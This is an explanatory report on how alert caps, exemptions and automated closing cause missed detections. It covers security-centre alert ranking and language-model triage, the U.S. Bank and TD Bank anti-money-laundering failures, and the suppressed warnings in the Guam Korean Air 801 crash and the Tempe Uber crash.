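| Score | Wazuh (7,661 of 23,116 alerts true) | Suricata (44 of 9,186 alerts true) | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
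| Accumulation (1 minute) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Variety (1 hour) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Rarity (1 day) | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Irregularity (1 day) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Combined | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Ranking by rarity worked almost perfectly on the Suricata alerts but put the Wazuh alerts in almost exactly the wrong order. In the Wazuh data, 62% of alerts reported a successful login to a mail server and were all false, while another 31% reported a certain web server error and were all true. The logins were spread over nearly four days, at roughly 3,600 a day, but the errors, about 7,200 of them, came in two short bursts within two minutes. On the day of the attack, the true alerts were about twice as common as the harmless logins, so the rarity score ranked the logins higher. The irregularity score also ranked the logins higher, because they came at random times while the two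 bursts were scored as regular.

The rarity score is based on the assumption that true alerts are rare because attacks are rare, but one attack can set off many alerts, depending on what the attacker does and how the rules count it. An intruder who tries thousands of web addresses can set off thousands of alerts, and the intruder in Illinois set off 1,069 with login attempts alone. The combined score still worked on the Wazuh data because rarity and irregularity together made up less than a quarter of the score.

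Yang and colleagues found that rare combinations of alerts marked all three successful attacks in their later period. Their score counts each type of alert once per machine per day and gives more points to types that are uncommon across the whole dataset, so a thousand repetitions of one alert on one machine in a day don't make it look common. This definition of rarity suits the purpose better, but three attacks are a very small sample, and the researchers did not test how many harmless machines staff would have to check before reaching the compromised ones.

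Dropping rarity would risk missing quiet attacks. One of the three Illinois attacks was an insider's cryptocurrency mining, which set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000. Accumulation and variety would both rank such an alert low, but a rarity score could compensate if few other alerts were of the same type. When Uetz and colleagues removed rarity and irregularity, the average AUROC hardly changed, but that average combines opposite effects on noisy and quiet attacks. On the Suricata data in the table, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95.

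An attacker who knows about the ranking could also try to avoid attention by leaving long gaps between steps. Uetz and colleagues point out that this is harder than it sounds, because one step often sets off several rules at once.

### Grouping alerts by context

*DeepCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system that groups alerts so that an analyst can judge many at once. For each new alert, a neural network estimates how relevant each earlier alert on the same machine within a fixed period is. The system then groups alerts with similar relevant histories. Analysts label each group, and later alerts that match a group receive its label automatically.

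DeepCASE implicitly assumes that alerts with similar contexts should have the same label, according to *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a case study of the method. This assumption fails if a backup program and a data thief cause the same sequence of alerts. The thief's alerts then join the backup group, and nobody reads them once an analyst has labelled that group harmless. Every later theft that produces the same sequence gets the same label, so it is missed too.

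When DeepCASE encounters unfamiliar activity, such as a sequence containing a type of alert that was not in its training data, it gives no verdict and returns the alert to an analyst. This helps against new kinds of attack, but not against those that resemble familiar activity. Ndichu and colleagues note that an attacker could in theory insert extra events to influence the grouping.

In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues report that DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. DeepCASE was originally tested on 10.5 million alerts from a real centre, of which 45,100 belonged to attacks. If the 0.001% refers to all 10.5 million, DeepCASE underestimated fewer than 105 alerts. Even if all of those belonged to attacks, they would be only about 0.2% of the attack alerts. That is a very good result, but it doesn't show whether the errors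 were scattered or concentrated in one kind of attack.

### Language models that close alerts

A language model can read an alert, look up related records and decide whether to pass the alert to a person or close it. If the model closes a true alert, that alert is lost. Three tests from 2026 found very different rates of loss.

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 true alerts in one test set and 4 of 5 in another, and it dismissed all 80 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one of the 55 true alerts but wrongly flagged 7 of the 80 false ones. The sets are too small to predict performance on a real stream of alerts. A model that wrongly flags 3% of false alerts would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80, yet at the supercomputing centre it would wrongly flag more than 400 a day.

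*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) used a larger set of 1,247 alerts and an older model, GPT-4.1. Of five existing approaches, the one with the highest F1 score missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. There were 26 attack alerts that all five missed, so using one approach to check another would not have caught them. A new procedure, AIDA, used the same model and missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, catching 23 of those 26. Its precision was 94.8%, so it would have escalated about 230 of the 1,247 alerts.

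The seven alerts AIDA missed included all three for one kind of attack, scanning for running services. Three alerts are too few to show that AIDA consistently misses this kind of attack. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two most common kinds.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) counted both the attack alerts that models wrongly closed and the attacks that were missed as a result. An attack can set off several alerts, and it disappears from the queue only if the model closes all of them. The models tested cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about three, but they also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 attack alerts they judged. This removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stage had detected, and recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

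Attacks that raise few alerts are again the most likely to be missed. If a model wrongly closes half of all true alerts and its errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of missing an attack that raises one alert, but only about a 3% chance of missing an attack that raises five, because it would have to close all five. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misclassifies one alert from an attack may misclassify the next for the same reason.

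The study also tested a fixed rule that let a model close an alert only if it reported confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk below 0.9. For the model that had missed 17 attacks, the rule recovered six but added 4.6 false alerts a day. The number of false alerts was still less than a quarter of the original, so the rule looks well worth having, although 11 attacks stayed hidden.

Further training did not reliably help. A small model that had learned from labelled examples closed 89% of false alerts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, raised this to between 94% and 99%. But every version also closed more attack alerts, even when the researchers multiplied the penalty for doing so by five. A second round of training on labelled examples did better, closing fewer attack alerts and the same share of false ones.

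Language models are also far slower and more expensive than simple scoring. AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents, which comes to roughly $1,500 a day for the supercomputing centre's 14,000 daily alerts. Uetz and colleagues found that risk scoring could process 413 alerts a second on a desktop computer. They argue that developers of more expensive methods should have to show that their methods rank alerts better.

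### Workload saved and alerts missed

Ndichu and colleagues define the *uninvestigated rate* as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision:

$$\text{uninvestigated rate} = \frac{\text{alerts with no decision}}{\text{all alerts}}$$

The share of alerts that get no decision has been proposed as one sign of alert fatigue, but the proposal includes no measured value from a real centre. This rate would be useful to know, but it does not show how many attacks a centre misses. In the example where staff read the top tenth of the queue, the rate is 90% whether they rank by severity or by combined risk, yet severity ranking misses about 15 of the 44 true alerts and the combined score misses one. If a centre counts a language model's closures as decisions, the rate can fall to zero even while the model closes alerts about real attacks.

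The number of true alerts missed therefore has to stand beside the workload saved.

| Method | Workload saved | True alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity ranking, top tenth read | 90% of alerts unread | 15.4 of 44 (35%) |
| Combined risk score, top tenth read | 90% of alerts unread | 1 of 44 (2%) |
| AIDA | about 82% of alerts closed | 7 of about 225 (3%) |
| Language models free to close alerts | about 90% of false alerts closed | 21–31 of 59 (36–53%) |
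| One of these models with the confidence rule | about 77% of false alerts closed | 17 of 59 (29%) |

Rows from different tests cannot be compared directly, because the tests used different alerts. Nearly one in five alerts in AIDA's test was true, compared with one in 200 in the ranking example. The two rankings can be compared with each other because they used the same data, as can the results for a model with and without the confidence rule.

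In the survey's table on language models, three of the seven studies report gains in speed, but the table does not give the share of true alerts missed for any of the three. One study reports 37% less investigation time, and another reports 58% less time to write a report. The third, a Microsoft trial of its own product, found that 149 novice analysts worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate, but an accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. Evidence from real centres is also scarce. Ndichu and colleagues found that only 9 of the 87 core studies in their survey used alerts from a real centre or tested a system in operation.

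## Alert limits and exempted transactions at two US banks

US banks have less freedom than security centres to decide how many alerts to read, because the law requires them to look for money laundering and report what they find. Two large banks nevertheless cut their alerts to what their staff could handle. U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its monitoring software could raise, and TD Bank excluded most kinds of payment from its software.

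### How banks screen payments

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a *suspicious activity report* on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or have no lawful purpose. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that passes information to investigators.

A large bank's software looks for patterns called *scenarios*, such as money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. Each scenario has thresholds, such as a total amount within five days. When an account crosses them, the software raises an alert. An investigator compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer and either closes the alert or files a report.

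A scenario with a badly chosen threshold can miss the activity it is meant to detect. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers often split their cash into smaller deposits. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a scenario for split deposits that alerts only above $10,000 a day and so misses deposits just under that amount.

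Banks seldom learn whether a customer was guilty, so they call an alert productive if it leads to a report. Their figures therefore measure suspicion rather than proven crime.

### U.S. Bank's limit of 500 alerts a month

U.S. Bank, the country's fifth-largest bank, began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. The U.S. Department of Justice described how the bank ran it in a statement of facts that the bank's parent company accepted as part of a 2018 settlement. One part of the program, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The other was a set of 22 rules called Queries.

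On the vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of one for every score above a chosen level. The bank cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. It also capped the six Queries that raised the most alerts.

The bank usually justified cutting the Security Blanket's quota on the grounds that the Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity, so investigators should spend their time on them. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it does not explain why the bank also capped the Queries, and the minutes of the meetings on Queries record no reason for those caps. In internal documents from as early as 2005, the bank described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels".

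For much of the period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that the number of suspicious activity reports was on track to be 47% above its 2007 level, while staff had grown by 15.6%. The shortage also affected leads that did not come from the software. In 2010 employees proposed a system to track subpoenas and other legal demands for customers' records, and expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The same officer replied that this was not practical until the bank had the staff.

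For wire payments, investigators chose which alerts to examine from a list. The list for June 2013 named more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. The bank also barred the Queries from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after the first, however suspicious the new activity. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a review of just three Queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

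The 90-day rule applied even if the investigator had closed the first alert without a report. A customer whose first alert was for something small and well explained could then move much larger sums for three months without setting off a Query. The rule probably seemed harmless because someone had supposedly just looked at the account.

### What the bank found just below its limits

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank checked what its alert caps missed by running *below-threshold tests*, in which investigators examined a sample of cases that had narrowly failed to become alerts. If hardly any of these cases deserved a report, the threshold was probably reasonable, but if many did, the bank should lower it and review more alerts.

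The December 2009 memo reported that investigators had tested 47 cases that fell less than 10% outside the threshold and filed reports on 17 of them. The memo gave this rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the anti-money-laundering officer that the rate over the past year had been between 30% and 80% for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives the average as 50%.

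At that rate, investigators would have filed a report on half of the cases they added. The members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had no one to investigate the extra alerts. The bank might still have used this information without hiring anyone. It was reading every alert from the 16 uncapped Queries, and if some of those alerts led to reports less often than the cases just below the caps, investigators could have reviewed the below-cap cases instead.

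In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. Its reason, according to the minutes, was that most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed then. The employee who devised this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers rose above the threshold. The bank would have reviewed even those customers' activity late.

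According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to address. The employee who wrote the minutes left that reason out, partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to see them and would disapprove.

The OCC had repeatedly warned bank officials not to set the level of monitoring by the size of the staff. The caps on alerts stayed in place after management changed in 2012 because the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, told the new officers that the OCC knew about the caps. He also deleted references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. In early 2014, a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the caps. FinCEN later penalised one former official personally, noting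 that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate.

### What the look-back found

In 2015 the OCC ordered the bank to find out what it had missed. The bank reanalysed transactions from the six months before it corrected each practice. The new analysis produced 24,179 additional alerts, which led to 2,121 suspicious activity reports on transactions worth $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. Most of the rest came from other gaps.

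About 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, far below the 50% in the earlier tests. The two figures are compatible because the tests covered only cases just under the limits of a few Queries, whereas the look-back went much further below the limits and included new or expanded rules. Multiplying the 50% by all the suppressed alerts would have greatly overestimated the number of missed reports. But the look-back covered only about six months of practices that had lasted at least five years, so the total number of missed reports was probably several times higher than the look-back found.

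Some of the other monitoring gaps were exemptions. From May 2009, people without an account could send money abroad through Western Union at the bank's branches, and SearchSpace did not monitor these transfers because no account was involved. In 2012, the bank handled $582 million in Western Union transactions, about half of them from people without accounts. Until June 2013, nobody investigated when branch staff reported possible laundering by these people. FinCEN says the look-back found more than $12 million in unreported suspicious transfers.

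Suspicious activity could also go unreported after an alert reached an investigator. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals by the brother of Scott Tucker, whose illegal payday-loan business took in more than $2 billion, most of which flowed through U.S. Bank. An analyst asked the branch for an explanation, but an employee there hesitated to contact such a valuable customer. As the 30-day deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report.

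### The payments TD Bank never monitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank by assets, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to Bank Secrecy Act and money-laundering conspiracy violations in a $1.8 billion settlement, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. Since about 2011, its monitoring software had not examined domestic ACH payments (electronic transfers used for wages and bills), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank.

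The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) calculated that the bank left 92% of its transactions unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. The average unmonitored transaction was therefore about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for monitored ones. The bank thus tended to monitor larger payments, and many of the unmonitored ones must have been ordinary wages and bills.

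But the bank had no analysis to justify leaving them out. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank told a regulator that it had historically rated ACH payments as low risk, and later could not find any document supporting that claim. Employees had asked for a scenario to cover ACH payments as early as 2012, but a senior manager refused. Later internal assessments reported that the software covered ACH payments, because it did cover the small share that went abroad. TD Bank has admitted only the facts in its plea agreements, which do not include everything in FinCEN's order.

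TD Bank's handling of the payment service Zelle shows how a bank can exempt a type of payment while appearing to monitor it. The bank introduced Zelle in 2017 and added it to two monitoring scenarios in 2020. One was triggered when $10,000 arrived within five days and the other when $9,000 left within five days, amounts chosen for wire transfers. Customers could send at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so they would have had to send 90% of that limit within five days to trigger the second scenario. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month, but it cited these scenarios to the OCC as its monitoring of Zelle.

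### How cost limits shaped the gaps

TD Bank expected each department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy it called a "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. Each new scenario would have produced more alerts and therefore more work for investigators.

Managers reviewing the scenarios for high-risk countries approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove countries that had become safer but could not add ones that had become more dangerous. Adding every country on the bank's own high-risk list to one group of cash-machine scenarios would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. In 2020 the bank also dropped a plan to include Zelle in certain terrorist-financing scenarios because it would have generated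 too many alerts.

The U.S. Department of Justice says that the bank removed at least nine scenarios and added none between 2014 and late 2022. FinCEN counts a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015. The two accounts differ about the start of the period, but in both, the bank then went years without adding any.

TD Bank's executives knew about the U.S. Bank case. After the 2018 settlement, one of them assured a committee that TD Bank tested below every threshold, whereas U.S. Bank had ignored or abandoned such tests. By then, TD Bank had effectively stopped this testing. Between 2018 and 2022, it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios.

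### What passed through the gaps

The table lists four schemes that moved money through TD Bank. The first three come from the criminal case and the last from FinCEN's order.

| Scheme | Money moved through TD Bank | Method | Gap in the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Ying Sze's network, 2018–2021 | about $474 million | Cash deposits, then bank cheques and wires | Scenarios for large business cash deposits off since 2011 |
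| Shell companies, supposedly dealing in precious metals, 2021–2023 | about $123 million | Cash deposits, then transfers between TD accounts | Same scenarios off; internal transfers exempt |
| Colombian withdrawals, 2019–2022 | over $39 million | Wires in, then cash machines in Colombia | Scenarios for similar accounts off since 2013 |
| Property investment fraud, 2018–2023 | over $300 million | More than 3,000 transactions, nearly half by cheque | Most cheques exempt |

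The shell companies are the clearest case of activity missed because of suppression. They deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account, which never set off an automated alert. The U.S. Department of Justice estimates that the scenario the bank had switched off would have raised about 161 alerts on that account. The bank filed no report until law enforcement contacted it, after nearly $120 million had passed through the account.

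The same scenario would have raised 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze controlled, but they might not have stopped him. Branch employees had already reported his group several times. In August 2020, the overloaded team that received such reports began telling branches not to report a customer again unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Some employees took this to mean that the bank accepted what Sze was doing. The bank eventually reported the network, but its reports omitted Sze and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity. He had also given branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards.

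The other two schemes also had several causes. The Colombian network bribed an employee to obtain debit cards, up to 46 for a single account. In the property fraud, cheques made up nearly half the transactions but just over $40 million of the money, so monitoring cheques would have covered only part of the total.

### A cap and an exemption under doubled volume

Suppose a bank can investigate 500 alerts a month and its software finds 1,000 unusual cases. Of these, 200 have high scores, and 60% of them deserve a report. Another 300 have medium scores, and 30% deserve one. The remaining 500 have low scores, and 10% deserve one. Investigators who start with the highest scores reach all the high and medium cases and find 120 + 90 = 210 of the 260 that deserve a report.

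If the volume doubles and the mix stays the same, there are 400 high-scoring cases, which leaves time for only 100 of the 600 middling ones. Investigators then find 240 + 30 = 270 of the 520 cases that deserve a report. The table also includes a second bank, which has no cap and investigates every case except those involving cheques. Cheques account for one in five of the cases that deserve a report.

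| | Normal month | Doubled volume |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that deserve a report | 260 | 520 |
| Found with a cap of 500 | 210 (81%) | 270 (52%) |
| Missed with a cap of 500 | 50 | 250 |
| Share deserving a report just below the cap | 10% | 30% |
| Found with cheques exempt | 208 (80%) | 416 (80%) |
| Cheque cases found with cheques exempt | 0 | 0 |

In the normal month the two banks have almost the same recall. When volume doubles, the capped bank misses five times as many cases because the cap automatically raises the score needed for an alert. A case with a middling score that investigators would have read in one month may go unread in the next. Hiring enough staff to read 1,000 alerts would bring its recall back to 81%. The bank that exempts cheques would still find no cheque cases, even with more investigators and highly suspicious cheques.

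A tight cap can also exclude the same money launderer every month. The Security Blanket looked for activity that was unusual for the customer, so someone who had laundered money steadily since opening the account might always have looked normal.

A bank can detect that a cap has become too tight by testing cases just below the threshold. In the example, the share of those cases that deserve a report rises from 10% to 30%, and U.S. Bank's results were higher still. This test misses exempt payments because the software doesn't score them. To find those, the bank needs to list every type of payment it handles and check whether any scenario covers it. TD Bank did this in 2023, when it was preparing to replace its software, and found that the new system would cover $220 billion more in transactions a month than the old one, an increase of 123%.

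A fixed score threshold would prevent the fall in recall, since alerts would double along with the volume. U.S. Bank switched the Security Blanket to fixed thresholds in February 2013, after a new officer ordered an end to the limit. However, it chose thresholds that would reproduce the old quota, and the monthly number of alerts stayed close to 500, varying between 380 and 610.

### The case for tuning

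Banks have good reasons to adjust scenarios so that they raise fewer alerts, a practice known as tuning. Even in U.S. Bank's look-back, which searched where the bank knew it had missed things, investigators closed more than ten alerts for each report they filed. A report also records only a suspicion, so filing twice as many reports does not necessarily help the police catch twice as many criminals.

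The FFIEC tells examiners that a bank cannot detect and report all potentially illicit transactions. It accepts thresholds if managers document and explain them, test them periodically, and have someone independent confirm that the system works. It also expects banks to have enough staff for their volume of transactions. U.S. Bank failed on testing, independent review and staffing, and TD Bank had no documents explaining its largest exemption. Neither case shows that a bank would have been punished for setting a threshold too high if it had met these conditions.

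TD Bank might have caught more by tuning its alert settings properly. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. In 2019 a consultant concluded that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. Better settings could have removed many of these alerts and left staff time for scenarios that covered cheques or Zelle. But early in the period the bank tuned mostly to reduce false positives, and in 2017 reviewers recommended that it also pay attention to capturing true positives.

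Closing the gaps would still have been expensive. TD Bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from its new software. U.S. Bank increased its compliance staff by 156% and spent more than $200 million on improvements after 2015. A bank could reasonably try to save money by, for example, monitoring only the riskier ACH payments, provided it also examined some of the others to see what it was missing.

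### Changes to US guidance in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve and other US agencies clarified that a bank that reports suspicious activity need not carry out a separate review afterward to see whether the activity has continued. Banks may still use suitably tailored automated monitoring to check for this. A bank that drops the manual reviews will depend more on its software to detect repeated activity, so a rule like U.S. Bank's 90-day suppression could do more damage than before.

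On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also replaces a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, including U.S. Bank and TD Bank. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach as more flexible in *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026).

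The OCC (2026) states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Banks must still by law run an adequate monitoring programme and report suspicious activity, and the examiners' manual still calls for tested thresholds. A bank that stopped testing below its thresholds today could therefore still face regulatory action, but examiners have one less reason to object before the bank misses reports it should have filed. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover using a language model to close alerts.

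## Suppressed warnings in the Guam air crash and the Tempe car crash

A collision warning is useful only in the seconds before impact, whereas a bank can report a missed suspicious payment months later, as U.S. Bank did after its look-back. Before a fatal air crash in Guam and a fatal car crash in Tempe, Arizona, operators had suppressed warnings or responses to avoid false alarms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had switched off altitude warnings around Guam's airport, and Uber had programmed its test car in Tempe to wait a second before braking in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes and considered simulations of what unsuppressed systems would have done.

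### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit a hill about three miles southwest of Guam's airport while coming in to land at night. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the airport's radar had a warning system designed for this kind of accident, but it raised no alert.

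The system, called the minimum safe altitude warning, is software in air traffic control's radar computers. Each aircraft transmits its altitude, and the software compares this with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is below a safe altitude, or the software predicts it soon will be, a controller gets a visual alert and an audible alarm. The controller must then warn the crew by radio.

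Nuisance alerts are hard to avoid because every aircraft that lands must come close to the ground. The software applies special rules in a box around the final approach to each runway to distinguish a normal landing from a dangerous descent. At Guam, it could alert when an aircraft dropped below a line set somewhat under the proper descent path. If such settings don't suit the airport, ordinary landings can set off alerts. The software's altitude predictions may also cause false alarms when a pilot is descending quickly but is about to level off. At Aspen, Colorado, the FAA had taken the system out of service because the mountains caused so many false alerts.

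### A temporary mask over the whole island

When the FAA installed the Guam system in 1990, it covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993, technicians prepared new software that blocked all alerts within 54 nautical miles, and this software went into service in February 1995. Only a ring one nautical mile wide remained active, about 3.6% of the original area. Guam is about 30 miles long, so the whole island was inside the blocked area.

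The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a document from the investigation's files, describes the mask as a deliberate change to eliminate many nuisance alerts. Local, regional and technical staff had reportedly agreed to use it until they found a better solution, but nobody could produce a record of the agreement. The FAA could not tell investigators the specific reasons for the change. FAA rules allowed staff to temporarily switch off warnings that interfered with operational priorities, and called for a brief written report.

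In July 1995, FAA evaluators reported that the mask was inhibiting warnings at the Guam facility. They listed this as an "informational" item, which required no corrective action, because the FAA had no established policy on operating the system. They also mentioned a new terrain map, which was late. In April 1996, new software went into service with the same mask. A second evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention the mask.

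On 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash, the FAA restored full coverage after adjusting the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. At that rate, the mask would have blocked about 16,000 alarms in the thirty months before the crash, and probably more under the old settings. The adjustment shows that the FAA had an alternative to masking the whole island.

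### What 64 seconds might have allowed

The FAA later simulated the flight with the mask removed. The system would have alerted the approach controller 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft passed through 1,700 feet when it should still have been at 2,000 feet or above.

The approach controller had already handed the flight over to the airport tower, and the tower controller had cleared it to land about 20 seconds before the simulated alert. To warn the pilots, the approach controller would have had to call the tower controller, who would then have had to radio the crew. If each step took 15 seconds, the pilots would have had about 34 seconds to climb. The NTSB concluded, in findings published in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), that 64 seconds would have been enough.

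This conclusion is reasonable about the time available, but it depends on everyone acting promptly. Controllers who had received 18 false alarms a day might have hesitated over another alarm. After the crash, the FAA surveyed 105 air traffic staff at ten facilities, and they disagreed about who should respond when an alert concerned an aircraft under a separate tower's control. Without the mask, there would have been a good chance of preventing the crash, though not a certainty.

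A second radar system at Guam, which the FAA had not masked, raised an alert on the flight only six seconds before impact. That was too late for the call to the tower, let alone a climb. The system used a single minimum altitude for the whole approach instead of following the descent path, and its alert was visual only.

### What else went wrong on Flight 801

The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause of the crash and the FAA's masking as a contributing factor. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides pilots down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the captain had to descend in steps, checking his altitude against a minimum at set distances. He had not fully briefed the crew for this kind of approach, expected to see the runway, and became confused about whether the glideslope was working. He descended below two of the minimums. The board also cited his fatigue and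 Korean Air's inadequate training.

The other safeguards also failed. The first officer and flight engineer did not challenge the captain early enough. They noticed the callouts from the aircraft's own ground warning system, and the first officer called for abandoning the landing, but the captain did not respond properly. The approach controller did not monitor the flight after handing it over. According to the FAA page, strictly following air traffic control procedures might have prevented the accident or made it less severe.

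Nobody recorded which of these safeguards the FAA expected to replace the masked warnings. They were also poor substitutes for one another. The ground warning depended on the captain who had made the mistake reacting to it, and without the altitude alarm, an attentive controller would have had to notice the descent unaided. A newer cockpit system would have first warned the crew about 60 seconds before impact, without relying on any controller. Korean Air was not required to have it, and nobody had yet certified it for that model of aircraft.

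### From detection to impact in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) names her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

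The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following timeline from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
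| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
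| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed from about 44 mph because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software normally predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from what that type of object usually does. But whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the previous positions. For example, if a woman crosses a road at 1.5 metres a second, after two seconds the software has positions three metres apart, which show that she is crossing. If it then reclassifies her, it has only her current position and may treat her as standing still.

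Even when the software consistently classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would move along her lane with the traffic rather than cross. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement, although it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

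Of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, these errors used up 4.4. The deliberate delay used up most of the rest.

### The one-second delay

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

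The concern was legitimate, since a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Following traffic was therefore a real hazard, although it is not clear from this count how many of the collisions followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

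Two limits on braking made the delay more damaging. Uber allowed the software to decelerate the car by at most 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and to increase the deceleration by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full permitted braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. If the car still could not avoid a collision within these limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

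Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than these limits allowed. When the delay began, the car was therefore already unable to stop in time within its limits, and a second later it would be closer to the hazard. Unless the other person had moved away or the alarm had proved false, the software would then classify the collision as unavoidable and would not brake hard, so the car responded more weakly in the most urgent situations than in less urgent ones.

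### How much difference a second makes

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v*, waits for a delay *d* and then brakes with constant deceleration *a*. It covers a distance *vd* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. If it recognises the hazard *T* seconds before it would reach it at its current speed, it has a distance *vT* in which to stop. Dividing by *v* gives the condition for stopping in time:

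$$T \ge d + \frac{v}{2a}$$

The table uses this formula with a deceleration of 7 m/s² and assumes that the brakes reach it immediately.

| Speed | Braking distance | Notice needed with no delay | Notice needed with a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) | 8.9 metres | 0.8 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) | 26.6 metres | 1.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

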